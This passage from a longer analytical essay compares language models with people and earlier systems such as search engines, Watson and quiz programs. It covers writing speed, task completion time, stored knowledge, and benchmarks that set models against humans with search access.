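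These studies don't show whether models can do professional work in more languages than people can. A model may well be able to draft a contract in more languages than any lawyer can, since few lawyers could do it in more than two or three. Testing this would require native-speaking lawyers to judge the drafts in each language, and none of the studies did anything similar. In Quechua or Guarani, the best models still do worse than millions of ordinary speakers.

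## Speed: writing, answering and finishing a task

A chatbot can write a page of Welsh faster than a Welsh speaker can read it, but it may not finish a piece of work sooner than a person would. People mean several things when they call a model fast. One is writing speed, the number of tokens per second it produces within one conversation. A company with millions of users also cares about throughput, the number of tokens per second its machines produce for all users together. Someone with a question wants to know how long a correct answer takes, and an employer wants to know when the work will be done. Estimating one of these speeds from another can give a result that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

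### Words per minute

People type more slowly than they talk, and talk more slowly than they read. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), about 168,000 volunteers copied sentences at an average of 52 words a minute. Audiobook narrators speak 140 to 180 words a minute, and other estimates of speaking speed are similar. Adults average 183 words a minute when reading aloud, according to Brysbaert, compared with the 238 used earlier for silent reading.

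Most of the highest-scoring models in the autumn of 2026 wrote between 50 and 100 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. At three quarters of a word per token, the upper end of that range comes to:

100 tokens × 0.75 words × 60 seconds = 4,500 words a minute

That is 30 times as fast as someone speaking 150 words a minute. Models on specialized hardware are much faster again.

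| Who or what | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average volunteer typing | | 52 |
| Audiobook narrator | | 140–180 |
| Adult reading silently | | 238 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 4,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "Ultrafast" service | up to 750 | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 765,000 |

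OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) gives the one for Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis confirmed the Kimi speed, which was 23 times that of the median provider of that model. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) thought a video of the Taalas chip would be pointless because it would look like a screenshot.

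No person can learn to read as fast as any of these models writes. A reader's eyes stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters each time, which works out to roughly 280 words a minute. A review that Brysbaert cites concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a large drop in comprehension. Measured only by how fast they produce text, models are therefore superhuman by a very wide margin.

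### When the model reasons first

The arithmetic changes if the model generates reasoning tokens before it answers. Suppose that a model writing 100 tokens a second produces 20,000 reasoning tokens and then a 300-word answer, which takes about 400 tokens:

(20,000 + 400) ÷ 100 = 204 seconds

300 words ÷ 3.4 minutes ≈ 88 words a minute

The user gets the answer more slowly than a person could have spoken it. In a more extreme, real case, Claude Opus 5.5 on its highest reasoning setting took 627 seconds to begin a 500-token answer (about 375 words) and 633 seconds in total to finish it. That is 36 words a minute, slower than the average typist in Dhakal's study, although the model writes more than 4,000 words a minute once it starts.

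This comparison favors humans in one respect, because the typing and speaking rates measure only the delivery of words. A person asked a hard question may think for an hour before saying anything. A fair test would include thinking time for both the person and the model. Still, the example shows that tokens per second don't reliably predict how long someone will wait for an answer.

Users can often choose how long a model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for five settings of that model. The results include a score that combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work.

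| Reasoning setting | Wait before the answer starts | Average time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 43 |
| Medium | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 52 |
| High | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes | 55 |
| Extra high | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 55 |
| Maximum | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes | 57 |

The model wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second at every setting, so almost all of the difference in time comes from how much it wrote. Moving from low to medium adds 3.5 minutes and nine points, while moving from high to maximum adds 11 minutes and only two points.

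Two models that write at nearly the same speed can also take very different amounts of time to finish a task. On their maximum settings, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 67 and 70 tokens a second once their answers had begun. (Artificial Analysis' newer figures for Astra are lower because they count the initial wait.) In September the two had the same index score, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. At those speeds, a task would take Astra about 7 minutes and Fable 5.1 about 19.

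The top-scoring model takes much longer to finish a task than the quickest one. In a later version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65, and takes 41.5 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna on its low setting as the quickest, at 0.6 minutes per task, but that model scored only 10.

### Why models read faster than they write

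A model writes one token at a time, so the network can't compute the hundredth token of an answer until the software has picked the ninety-ninth. But when the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already there, so the chips can process thousands of them at once.

Much of the time spent writing goes on moving weights rather than on arithmetic. For every token, the chip has to fetch the relevant weights from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token. Suppose that each takes up one byte and that the memory can deliver 5 trillion bytes a second:

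5 trillion ÷ 49 billion ≈ 102 tokens a second

Faster arithmetic would not raise this limit. With a long prompt, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens, so a model can process a book-length prompt in far less time than it would need to write a book.

Engineers get around the limit in several ways. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, since it can check existing text in parallel, just as it reads it. Diffusion models draft a whole block of text and then refine all of it in several passes. Inception's Mercury models work this way, and Mercury 2.5 writes 1,178 tokens a second. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that keep weights in on-chip memory, where they are much quicker to reach.

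People also read faster than they write, but the gap is much smaller. An adult reads about four and a half times as fast as the average volunteer types.

### What faster text costs

Since the chip has to fetch every weight it uses, a smaller model can write faster on the same hardware. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes developers as always having had to choose between speed and intelligence, though Cerebras sells fast chips and has an interest in presenting it that way. The leaderboard supports the claim. The fastest model with an index score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, wrote 428 tokens a second and scored 14, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Neither Celeris-1 nor Mercury 2.5 had an index score.

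The Taalas chip is the extreme case. It produces the fastest text available, but from a single model built into the hardware, a small one from July 2024 with 8 billion weights. The company stored each weight in only three or six bits, and rounding this heavily usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Willison expects a long delay before the company can put a newer model on a chip, so its customers have to use a model that is years out of date.

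OpenAI's Ultrafast service avoids most of this trade-off by running a large model on Cerebras hardware, at up to 14 times the standard speed. When OpenAI announced it on 13 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's best model. GPT-6 Astra came out three weeks later and scored six points higher on the index.

Customers can also pay for speed. According to Willison, Anthropic charged $37.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 on very long prompts, and $225 in its fast mode. That is six times the price for what was originally two and a half times the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* found that fast mode had since slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, while standard mode ran at 40. The firm's own staff had also, for the first time, given up the most capable model for a faster one, and paid extra for it.

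### One stream and many

Companies can trade the speed of each conversation for throughput, the chip's total output. If a chip fetches a weight once and uses it for 50 users' conversations, it does much more work per fetch. Suppose one user alone on a chip gets 100 tokens a second, while 50 users sharing it get 60 each. Throughput rises from 100 to 3,000 tokens a second, but each user waits longer for an answer. OpenAI's *Jalapeño first results*, on the company's own chip, therefore reports tokens per user alongside throughput per kilowatt.

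Throughput is better compared with the output of a workforce than with that of one person. A thousand streams at 100 tokens a second produce 4.5 million words a minute, as much as 87,000 average typists. A large enough workforce could match that output, but one customer can start a thousand copies of a model within minutes and stop them again in the evening, without recruiting or training anyone.

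Running more streams in parallel helps with work that divides into independent parts, such as summarizing ten thousand letters. It helps much less when each step needs the result of the one before, just as each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it. A thousand copies of a model therefore can't finish a long calculation of this kind in a thousandth of the time.

### Ten bits a second

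Some people prefer to compare how much information people and models produce, rather than how many words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on connecting brains to computers, discusses Zheng and Meister's survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated information rates for typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that all tended to be around 10 bits a second.

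The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes per second. In typing, only the choice of key counts, because pressing a key harder doesn't change the text. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can usually guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

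A model writing 100 tokens a second, with about four characters per token, would produce 400 bits a second by the same method. It is tempting to conclude that the model thinks 40 times as fast as a person. But the method counts only what changes the outcome, and reasoning tokens are not part of the answer. In the example with 20,000 reasoning tokens, only the 400 tokens of the answer count:

400 tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit ÷ 204 seconds ≈ 8 bits a second

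So the same model is either 40 times as fast as a person or slightly slower, depending on whether it reasons first.

The figure of one bit per character is also questionable here. It comes from experiments in which people guessed letters, and models are better than people at predicting text. The same page contains less information when measured against a model's predictions than against a person's.

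A deeper problem is that bits measure how many alternatives an answer rules out, not how hard the answer was to find. A radiologist who decides whether a tumor is malignant produces at most one bit, perhaps after ten minutes of study and certainly after years of training. Someone hitting number keys at random produces more than three bits per keystroke. Zheng and Meister's estimate is an interesting fact about people, but dividing a model's token rate by it gives very little evidence of whether the model or the person is more capable.

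### Timing people and models on the same work

The best-known comparison of working time comes from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Early results suggested that models could do certain tasks about 100 times as fast as experts, at nearly the same quality, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. At that rate, a model would do eight hours' work in just under five minutes. The figure covers only the time the model runs, not the time a person spends preparing the instructions, checking the result and fixing it.

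The ratio may also have changed, because newer models can do more or less work on each task. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 turns per task, Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 and GPT-6 Astra took 24, where a turn is one round of writing or using a tool. Astra's rating was about 45 points below Sol's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra may have lost quality by stopping too early, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

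*Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the two-hour engineering test Anthropic gives to job candidates than anyone who had ever taken it. Anthropic got this result with "parallel test-time compute", meaning the model worked on several attempts at once. A candidate gets one attempt, so the model's advantage in throughput contributed to its score. That advantage seems legitimate when measuring what an employer can get done in two hours, but less so when judging whether one copy of the model is a better engineer than one candidate.

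Other tests time only the models. In simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a total cost of $75. Many programmers would probably need longer than 5.4 minutes just to read the code. But without human times, neither result shows how much faster the model is than a person, and 40 minutes per task at a computer doesn't look obviously superhuman.

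The length of the tasks a model can complete is separate from its speed, because task length usually refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model takes.

### Deadlines and errors

Speed is part of competence whenever a late answer is useless. An interpreter who produces a perfect translation ten minutes after the speaker has left has failed. A deadline can also keep a model from performing at the level of its best score. If GPT-6 Astra had five minutes for a typical task on the index, it would usually finish in time only on its low setting, which scores 43 instead of 57. Claude Opus 5.5 on its maximum setting would be too slow to use in a live conversation.

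A quick wrong answer can be worse than no answer, which is why most of the quizbowl teams gained points by sometimes muting their AI teammates.

Fast but unreliable work is more valuable when software can check it. Suppose that a model solves a programming problem on one attempt in ten, and that an automatic test recognizes a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

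1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

In practice, repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent. Kryukov and Petrov's 63 runs covered 21 tasks three times each, and Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved. More speed would have helped with the other two failures, but retrying does little when the model lacks something it needs.

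Much professional work has no automatic test, so a person has to check it. Suppose that a lawyer needs 60 minutes to draft a document and a model needs 5. The lawyer takes 20 minutes to check the model's draft, and one draft in four is so bad that the lawyer has to start again. The average time is:

5 + 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 40 minutes

The model drafts 12 times as fast as the lawyer, but the work is finished only one and a half times as fast. Making the model 14 times faster, as the Ultrafast service does for GPT-5.6 Sol, would save less than five minutes. Halving the share of bad drafts would save seven and a half minutes. If errors were so hard to find that checking took 50 minutes, the average time would rise to 70 minutes, and the lawyer would finish sooner by writing the document alone.

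Checking a model's text also takes at least as long as reading it. If a model writes 4,500 words in a minute, a person needs 19 minutes to read them, before looking up any sources.

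## Encyclopedias, search engines and quiz machines as precedents

Anyone who checks a model's text against Wikipedia or Google is using another machine that holds far more facts than a person can learn. People have used these machines for more than twenty years without calling them superhuman, which suggests an argument against using the word for language models:

1. Wikipedia and Google hold more facts, in more languages, than any person does, and return them faster.
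2. Nobody calls Wikipedia or Google superhumanly capable.
3. A language model's advantage over people is of the same kind.
4. So a language model isn't superhumanly capable either.

### How much Wikipedia and Google hold

*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019), a study of quiz-playing programs, puts the number of people, places, books and other subjects in Wikipedia at six million. The English edition has since passed seven million articles and contains roughly five billion words. A diligent reader who gets through 1.25 billion words in a lifetime would finish about a quarter of it. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, with over 60 million articles in total.

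Google's search index is much bigger. The company says that it covers hundreds of billions of web pages and takes up more than 100 million gigabytes. At two bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights could store at most:

1.6 trillion × 2 bits = 3.2 trillion bits = 400 gigabytes

The index is 250,000 times as large. This ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because web pages repeat each other and contain a lot of formatting code. But a search engine can find a fact that appears on only one page, while a language model may barely retain it. If holding more facts than any person were enough to make a system superhumanly capable, Google would qualify more clearly than any language model.

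A search engine is not always a faster way to get an answer than asking a person. Google returns a list of pages in well under a second, but the user still has to find the answer on one of them. A person who knows the capital of Australia can say "Canberra" before someone else has typed the question.

### Why nobody calls Wikipedia superhuman

A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but people rarely call forklifts superhumanly strong, because the description would be true but uninteresting. Similarly, Wikipedia is superhuman at storing facts and Google is superhuman at finding pages, in the sense in which Morris and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. If "superhumanly capable" means only that a system beats everyone at some task, Wikipedia qualifies even though people don't usually describe it that way.

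A defender of the argument could reply that being superhumanly capable requires being able to use knowledge, as a doctor does when treating patients. Wikipedia can't do this, so it isn't superhumanly capable in this stronger sense. But then the argument works only if a language model is just as unable to use what it stores, which is the point in dispute.

### What a model does that a reference work cannot

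A language model can answer questions whose answers aren't written on any page. The best models get more than half of Humanity's Last Exam right without searching, although its organizers removed questions that were easy to look up. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains how a model can respond sensibly to a prompt that never appeared in its training text. During training, the model learns which different-looking contexts to treat as similar, so it continues a new prompt much as the training text continued after similar contexts.

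A model can also combine sources. When someone asks about an injury at work, a search engine finds separate pages on the medicine, the law and the insurance, while a model can write one answer that draws on all three.

Reference works give every reader the same text. In a talk described by the John Templeton Foundation, the psychologist Alison Gopnik recalled Socrates' complaint that a reader can't question a book. Someone using a language model can ask for a simpler explanation of kidney disease, or mention a second illness and get a different answer.

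Finally, models carry out tasks. An article about Ruby on Rails may help a programmer fix a website, but Claude Fable 5.1 fixed or extended the code in most of Kryukov and Petrov's tests.

Google now puts answers written by a language model above many of its search results, so the precedent is the older search engine that returned only links. A model also has some disadvantages compared with that older kind. If nobody has written a page on a subject, a search engine has no page to return, whereas a model may invent what the page would have said. A search engine also reproduces a rare page as exactly as a popular one, and its user can see who wrote it.

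A language model's advantage is therefore like Wikipedia's only in the facts it stores. The argument is a good reason not to infer much from a large store of facts, but it can't rule out that a model does something superhuman with them.

### Watson's thumb

Quiz machines are a closer precedent than Wikipedia, because they gave answers and beat the best human players. IBM's Watson won a two-game match of *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 with 77,147 points. Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, finished with 24,000 and Brad Rutter with 21,600. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that about two dozen researchers had worked on Watson for four years.

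In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue, a light comes on, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A player who presses before the light comes on can't press again for about a quarter of a second. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reported that Watson, when confident, could press within 10 milliseconds of the light. A surgeon told The New Yorker (2011) that a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognize a signal and another 100 to press.

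Good players make up for their slow reactions by anticipating the light, and sometimes press the buzzer with almost no delay. Watson didn't anticipate the light. Rutter beat Watson to the buzzer a couple of times, and both he and Jennings said Watson's speed wasn't necessarily unfair. But in *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, an essay written after the match, Jennings said the fastest thumb wins more games than the fastest brain, even when all the players are human.

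Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of Jennings's class all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70 percent of the time, which leaves about 15 percent for each opponent. On clues that all three players knew, Watson would therefore answer nearly five times as many as either opponent. Such clues were common, since by the same estimates the ten best players in the show's history try to answer about 86 percent of clues and get about 92 percent of those right.

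In one round of the match, Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. Jennings had answered only 62 percent of the clues during his winning streak, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), and most of his opponents then were much weaker than Rutter.

So the score is poor evidence that Watson had more knowledge than Jennings and Rutter. The last clue of each game is a better test, because every player writes down an answer without buzzing. In the first game, the players had to name a US city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto. One clue is weak evidence, though, and Watson bet only $947 because its confidence in the answer was low.

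Even with its buzzer, Watson lost 16 of 55 practice games against strong former contestants. Its speed also depended on the format. Watson took about three seconds to work out an answer, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, so it needed some of the time that the host spent reading the clue.

Before the match, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) suggested in *Building Watson* that such technology could support professionals in health care, security and other fields. IBM planned to announce, the day after the final episode, a project with two universities to build an assistant for doctors. But a cancer center in Texas shelved a Watson project after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. IBM used the name Watson for several products, so not all of these were failures of the machine that played *Jeopardy!*. Still, they show that winning a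 quiz was a poor predictor of what the technology could do in a hospital.

### Studio Ousia's quiz system

In 2017, a program from the Japanese company Studio Ousia beat six quiz experts at quizbowl by 425 points to 200. One of the six had won $250,000 on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* and another was a three-time national champion. Quizbowl players can interrupt the question, so fast reflexes helped the program much less than they helped Watson.

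*Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on about 100,000 old quiz questions. One neural network averaged numerical representations of a question's words and matched the result to an answer. Another predicted the type of answer, such as an author or a building. Conventional search methods compared the question with Wikipedia articles and old questions. A final program combined the results into a score for each possible answer, and the system buzzed when its best answer scored above 0.6 and it had received at least 15 words of the question.

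In tests, the system was right 97 percent of the time when it had the whole question, and 56 percent of the time after one sentence. But it could only choose from a fixed list, which had 5,484 answers in those tests. A typical question describes a character who finds he no longer likes milk and prefers rotten food. The system could label this question "Franz Kafka", but it couldn't write a sentence about Kafka or produce an explanation of its answer.

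Rodriguez and colleagues found signs that similar programs relied heavily on matching words. One program correctly answered "turbulence" to a question about "this phenomenon", but changed its answer when they replaced "phenomenon" with "event". All their programs correctly answered a hard question about Mughal emperors after one sentence, probably because an old question had used nearly the same words.

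The result of a single match also depends a lot on the machine, the opponents and the questions. Rodriguez and colleagues' own program beat Jennings in 2015, lost to a team by 145 to 345 in 2016, and won by 260 to 215 in 2017. An early version of Studio Ousia's system lost to high school students in 2016. So the 425 to 200 victory doesn't show that the system was better than every human player, though it clearly played as well as very good ones.

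These machines are better evidence for the sceptics than Wikipedia is. They matched or beat experts at a test of broad knowledge under time pressure but could do almost nothing else, a combination that would be bizarre in a person. So a language model's quiz scores alone can't show that it is competent at medicine or law. But language models also write legal letters and computer programs, which Studio Ousia's system couldn't have attempted.

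### Language models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think that comparing language models with libraries and search engines explains what the models are, and doesn't just deflate claims about them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik calls the models "cultural technologies" like writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia. Such technologies let people use information that others have created.

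Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*. They argue that large models summarize an enormous body of human writing and should not be seen mainly as intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and form new goals. The models' summary is lossy, meaning that it leaves out detail that nobody can recover from it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

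Farrell and colleagues see models as more than bigger encyclopedias because models can also reorganize and transform what they summarize. They compare models in this respect with markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, combines information from millions of buyers and sellers, most of whom know very little about each other.

Given that comparison, someone could agree that a model is a cultural technology and still think it superhuman at certain tasks. A market sets prices for a whole economy, which no individual could do. Shalizi, who co-wrote the *Science* article, notes that markets and bureaucracies achieve things individual minds can't, but isn't sure whether large models do too, or what they might achieve.

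Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine an obvious objection to comparing language models to photocopiers, which is that models write new sentences while photocopiers reproduce sentences people wrote. They answer with the example of a simple program that replaces the name in a human-written sentence with another name. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it still means something because its words and grammar come from people.

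They think new names are a harder problem. A model can make something up, name it, and keep using that name for it. The name can't have inherited its reference from earlier text, because no earlier text used it this way. They argue that it would be simpler to explain such cases by saying that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. If interpretationism is true, this is evidence that the model really has them. Interpretationism is the theory that a system has beliefs and desires whenever attributing them to it explains its behavior well.

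This is a serious objection to the claim that models are only like libraries, but it is more about whether they have minds than about what they can do. For example, a contract clause can protect a tenant even if all its meaning comes from lawyers who wrote earlier contracts.

A more practical objection is that the technology has changed since the *Science* article. Farrell and colleagues write that models "simply sample and generate text and images". That still fairly describes how a model produces text, but models now also search the web and run programs, and may detect an error in the result and try something else. Such a system does act on its surroundings and respond to what happens, at least during a task.

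Gopnik has said she would change her mind if a system explored the external world by itself and changed what it thinks as a result. Current models do a little of this when they search and test code, but much less than a two-year-old, who remembers what they learned yesterday. Farrell and Shalizi still defended the view in 2026. Their *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

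### Block's look-up table

These comparisons raise the question of whether it matters how a system produces its answers, if the answers are good enough. Maudlin's example of a look-up table comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and storing them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line.

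The machine could talk about anything for an hour as sensibly as a person. Block concludes that it would still be no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers had thought of every reply. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior.

A lookup table that gave the right answer to every medical question would be superhuman at answering medical questions. So even if language models only retrieve text, they could still be superhumanly capable.

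Nobody could build Block's machine, though. Suppose that there were only two sensible ways to continue a conversation at each token. A conversation of 300 tokens could then go in:

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways

There are far more possible conversations than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with roughly a trillion weights can't store a reply for each one, so it has to use the same weights for many different conversations. When it answers a wide range of new questions well, it must have learned something more general than a list of replies.

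A program can learn something more general than a list, as the one that stopped answering "turbulence" when one word changed had done, but what it has learned may still be shallow. Introspection doesn't help much in telling shallow methods from deep ones. Jennings felt that his own brain did more or less what Watson did, weighing the clues until he was sure enough to buzz.

The mechanism matters mainly for predicting how a system will do on questions it hasn't been asked yet. If Jennings answers a clue about narcolepsy correctly, we can assume he would also understand a friend who described the symptoms in different words. Watson answered that clue correctly in the match, but that gave us no reason to assume it could help a patient.

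## People with search access as the fair baseline

A lawyer who can't remember which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas case can look it up. The tests of factual breadth described so far don't let people look things up, although most people whose work depends on facts can use a search engine. If a person with a search engine can match a model, the model's huge memory may save time without making it more capable than that person.

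### Should the person be allowed to search?

The main argument for letting people search is that clients and patients care whether an answer is right, and rarely whether it came from memory. A doctor who checks a dose before prescribing it is better than one who relies on recall. Examiners ban notes partly because recall is a sign that a student understands the material, but it is a weaker sign of understanding in a model.

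On the other hand, the claim that models know more than any person is about memory. Letting the person use Google tests something else, much as letting a chess champion consult a chess program would. The web also contains much of the text that models learn from, so the person can read the original pages while the model has only what its weights retained. Using what the weights retained is no more cheating than using what one has studied, though sceptics may object that the model brings a compressed library into the exam.

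If neither the person nor the model can search, the test measures which of them knows more. If only the person can search, it measures whether the model's memory can replace looking things up. If both can search, it measures which of them is better at research. This last comparison is the fairest for judging capability, because people and current chatbots both normally work with search.

"A person with search" is also becoming harder to define, because a Google search may now return an answer that a language model wrote. Researchers who want a purely human score have to forbid these answers as well as chatbots.

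### Short questions about obscure facts

Search removes most of a model's advantage on short factual questions. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a set of 4,326 that OpenAI had released. The answers include the longitude of Lilongwe and the name of the drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker). The researchers discarded many near-duplicates (the original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and favored questions that leading models got wrong.

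Of the models Haas and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best closed-book score, at 55.6 out of 100. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. With search tools, models come close to a perfect score, so the test is useful only as a measure of memory.

A person with a browser would presumably do well too, because every question in the original set came with links to at least two web pages. But at two minutes per question, answering all 1,000 would take 33 hours.

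Search helps less when a question requires several facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, describes two sets of questions in Russian. Web search makes many questions in the easier set much easier, but many in the harder set require comparing facts or checking claims even after a search. One question in the harder set asks for four rodents in order of size: capybara, mara, rock cavy and guinea pig. A search engine can find a page on each animal, but the person searching still has to compare their sizes.

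### Science questions outside one's own field

Half an hour of searching may help little if someone lacks the background to understand the results. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had people who had or were pursuing doctorates write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the question's field got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent, although they could use the whole web except chatbots and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

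Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. If the outsiders worked out a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then:

k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.34, so k = 0.12

By this estimate, they could work out only about one in eight answers, even with web access. Their score is low partly because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders got wrong.

Even without search, models now do so well on these questions that the test can no longer rank the best ones. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that most of the outsiders got wrong, from its main index in September 2026 for this reason. The questions have been public since 2023, so some models may have been trained on them. Even so, a leading model without search very probably answers chemistry questions better than a physicist with search.

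### How quiz players search

Searching well takes knowledge. In *Cheater's Bowl*, He, Mao and Boyd-Graber (2022) turned cheating at online quizzes into a game, in which 31 quiz players spent a week answering questions with tools for searching Wikipedia. The players saw only the one or two hardest clues of each quizbowl question, and the researchers had removed the questions that an existing program could answer. The players got 56 percent of the quizbowl questions right, with some help from programs that suggested search terms and answers.

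The players' queries averaged 2.7 words, while those of two question-answering programs averaged 7.0 and 12.8. Players tended to pick the most specialized term. One question asked which modern country was once ruled by renegade soldiers called "dahije", who massacred its elite, known as "knez". A player searched for "knez" and a variant spelling, found that these were common Slavic titles, and then searched for "dahije", which led to the answer, Serbia.

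About 16 percent of the players' queries contained words that were not in the question or in the pages they had found. For a question about a chemist called Evans, one player searched for "Evans auxiliary", which requires knowing some chemistry. The programs could only reuse words they had already seen, and they couldn't abandon a bad lead. One program searching for a Brazilian president who had seized power in 1930 found a page about a Nigerian president and added his name to its next query.

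Today's models can choose their own search terms and change direction as they search. The finding that people who know more about a subject can search it better is more likely to last. If this is also true of models, their breadth of knowledge helps them even when both people and models can search.

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 match in which search added almost nothing. A team that included professors and quiz champions played against computers on 50 questions that people had typed into Google. A player could first answer alone from memory. If neither side answered correctly, the team could discuss the question for 30 seconds, and could then discuss it again with excerpts from search results.

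Only four questions got as far as the search results. The team answered one of them, naming the second largest city in Ethiopia by going through the Ethiopian cities they already knew. The match is weak evidence against search because the excerpts came from using the question itself as the query. The players couldn't choose their own search terms, which the players in Cheater's Bowl did so well.

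### Two hours with a browser

BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, consists of questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find. People with a browser and no AI tools solved about 29 percent of them within two hours and gave up on the rest. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 has since scored 84.4 percent on BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 83.4 percent.

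Lee and colleagues wrote a similar test that relies on Korean websites. One question asks for a song released in 2025 that is the fourth track on its album, has a five-character title and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times. Four native Korean speakers attempted 60 of the questions between them, with 30 minutes for each. They could use search engines but not language models. GPT-5.5 could make up to ten searches per question.

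| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean speakers | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly three times as many questions as the people did. But if each wrong answer subtracted a point, as on AA-Omniscience, both would score 2. Each was right on slightly more than half of the questions it answered. The people ran out of time on 44 questions, so they would probably have done better with more time to search, whereas the model's main problem was accepting wrong answers.

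The models often went wrong after finding useful pages. One model, asked for a Korean pop group that met several conditions, chose Winner, which failed the condition about albums. The correct answer was Ladies' Code. A careful person would check a candidate against every condition, but that takes time.

An AI agent wrote half of the 60 questions, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that two weaker models failed. People wrote the other 30, of which GPT-5.5 solved 15 and the Korean speakers solved 1. These questions are also unlike most searches, because the writers looked for answers that a direct search would not find, whereas someone looking up a train time can usually find it at once.

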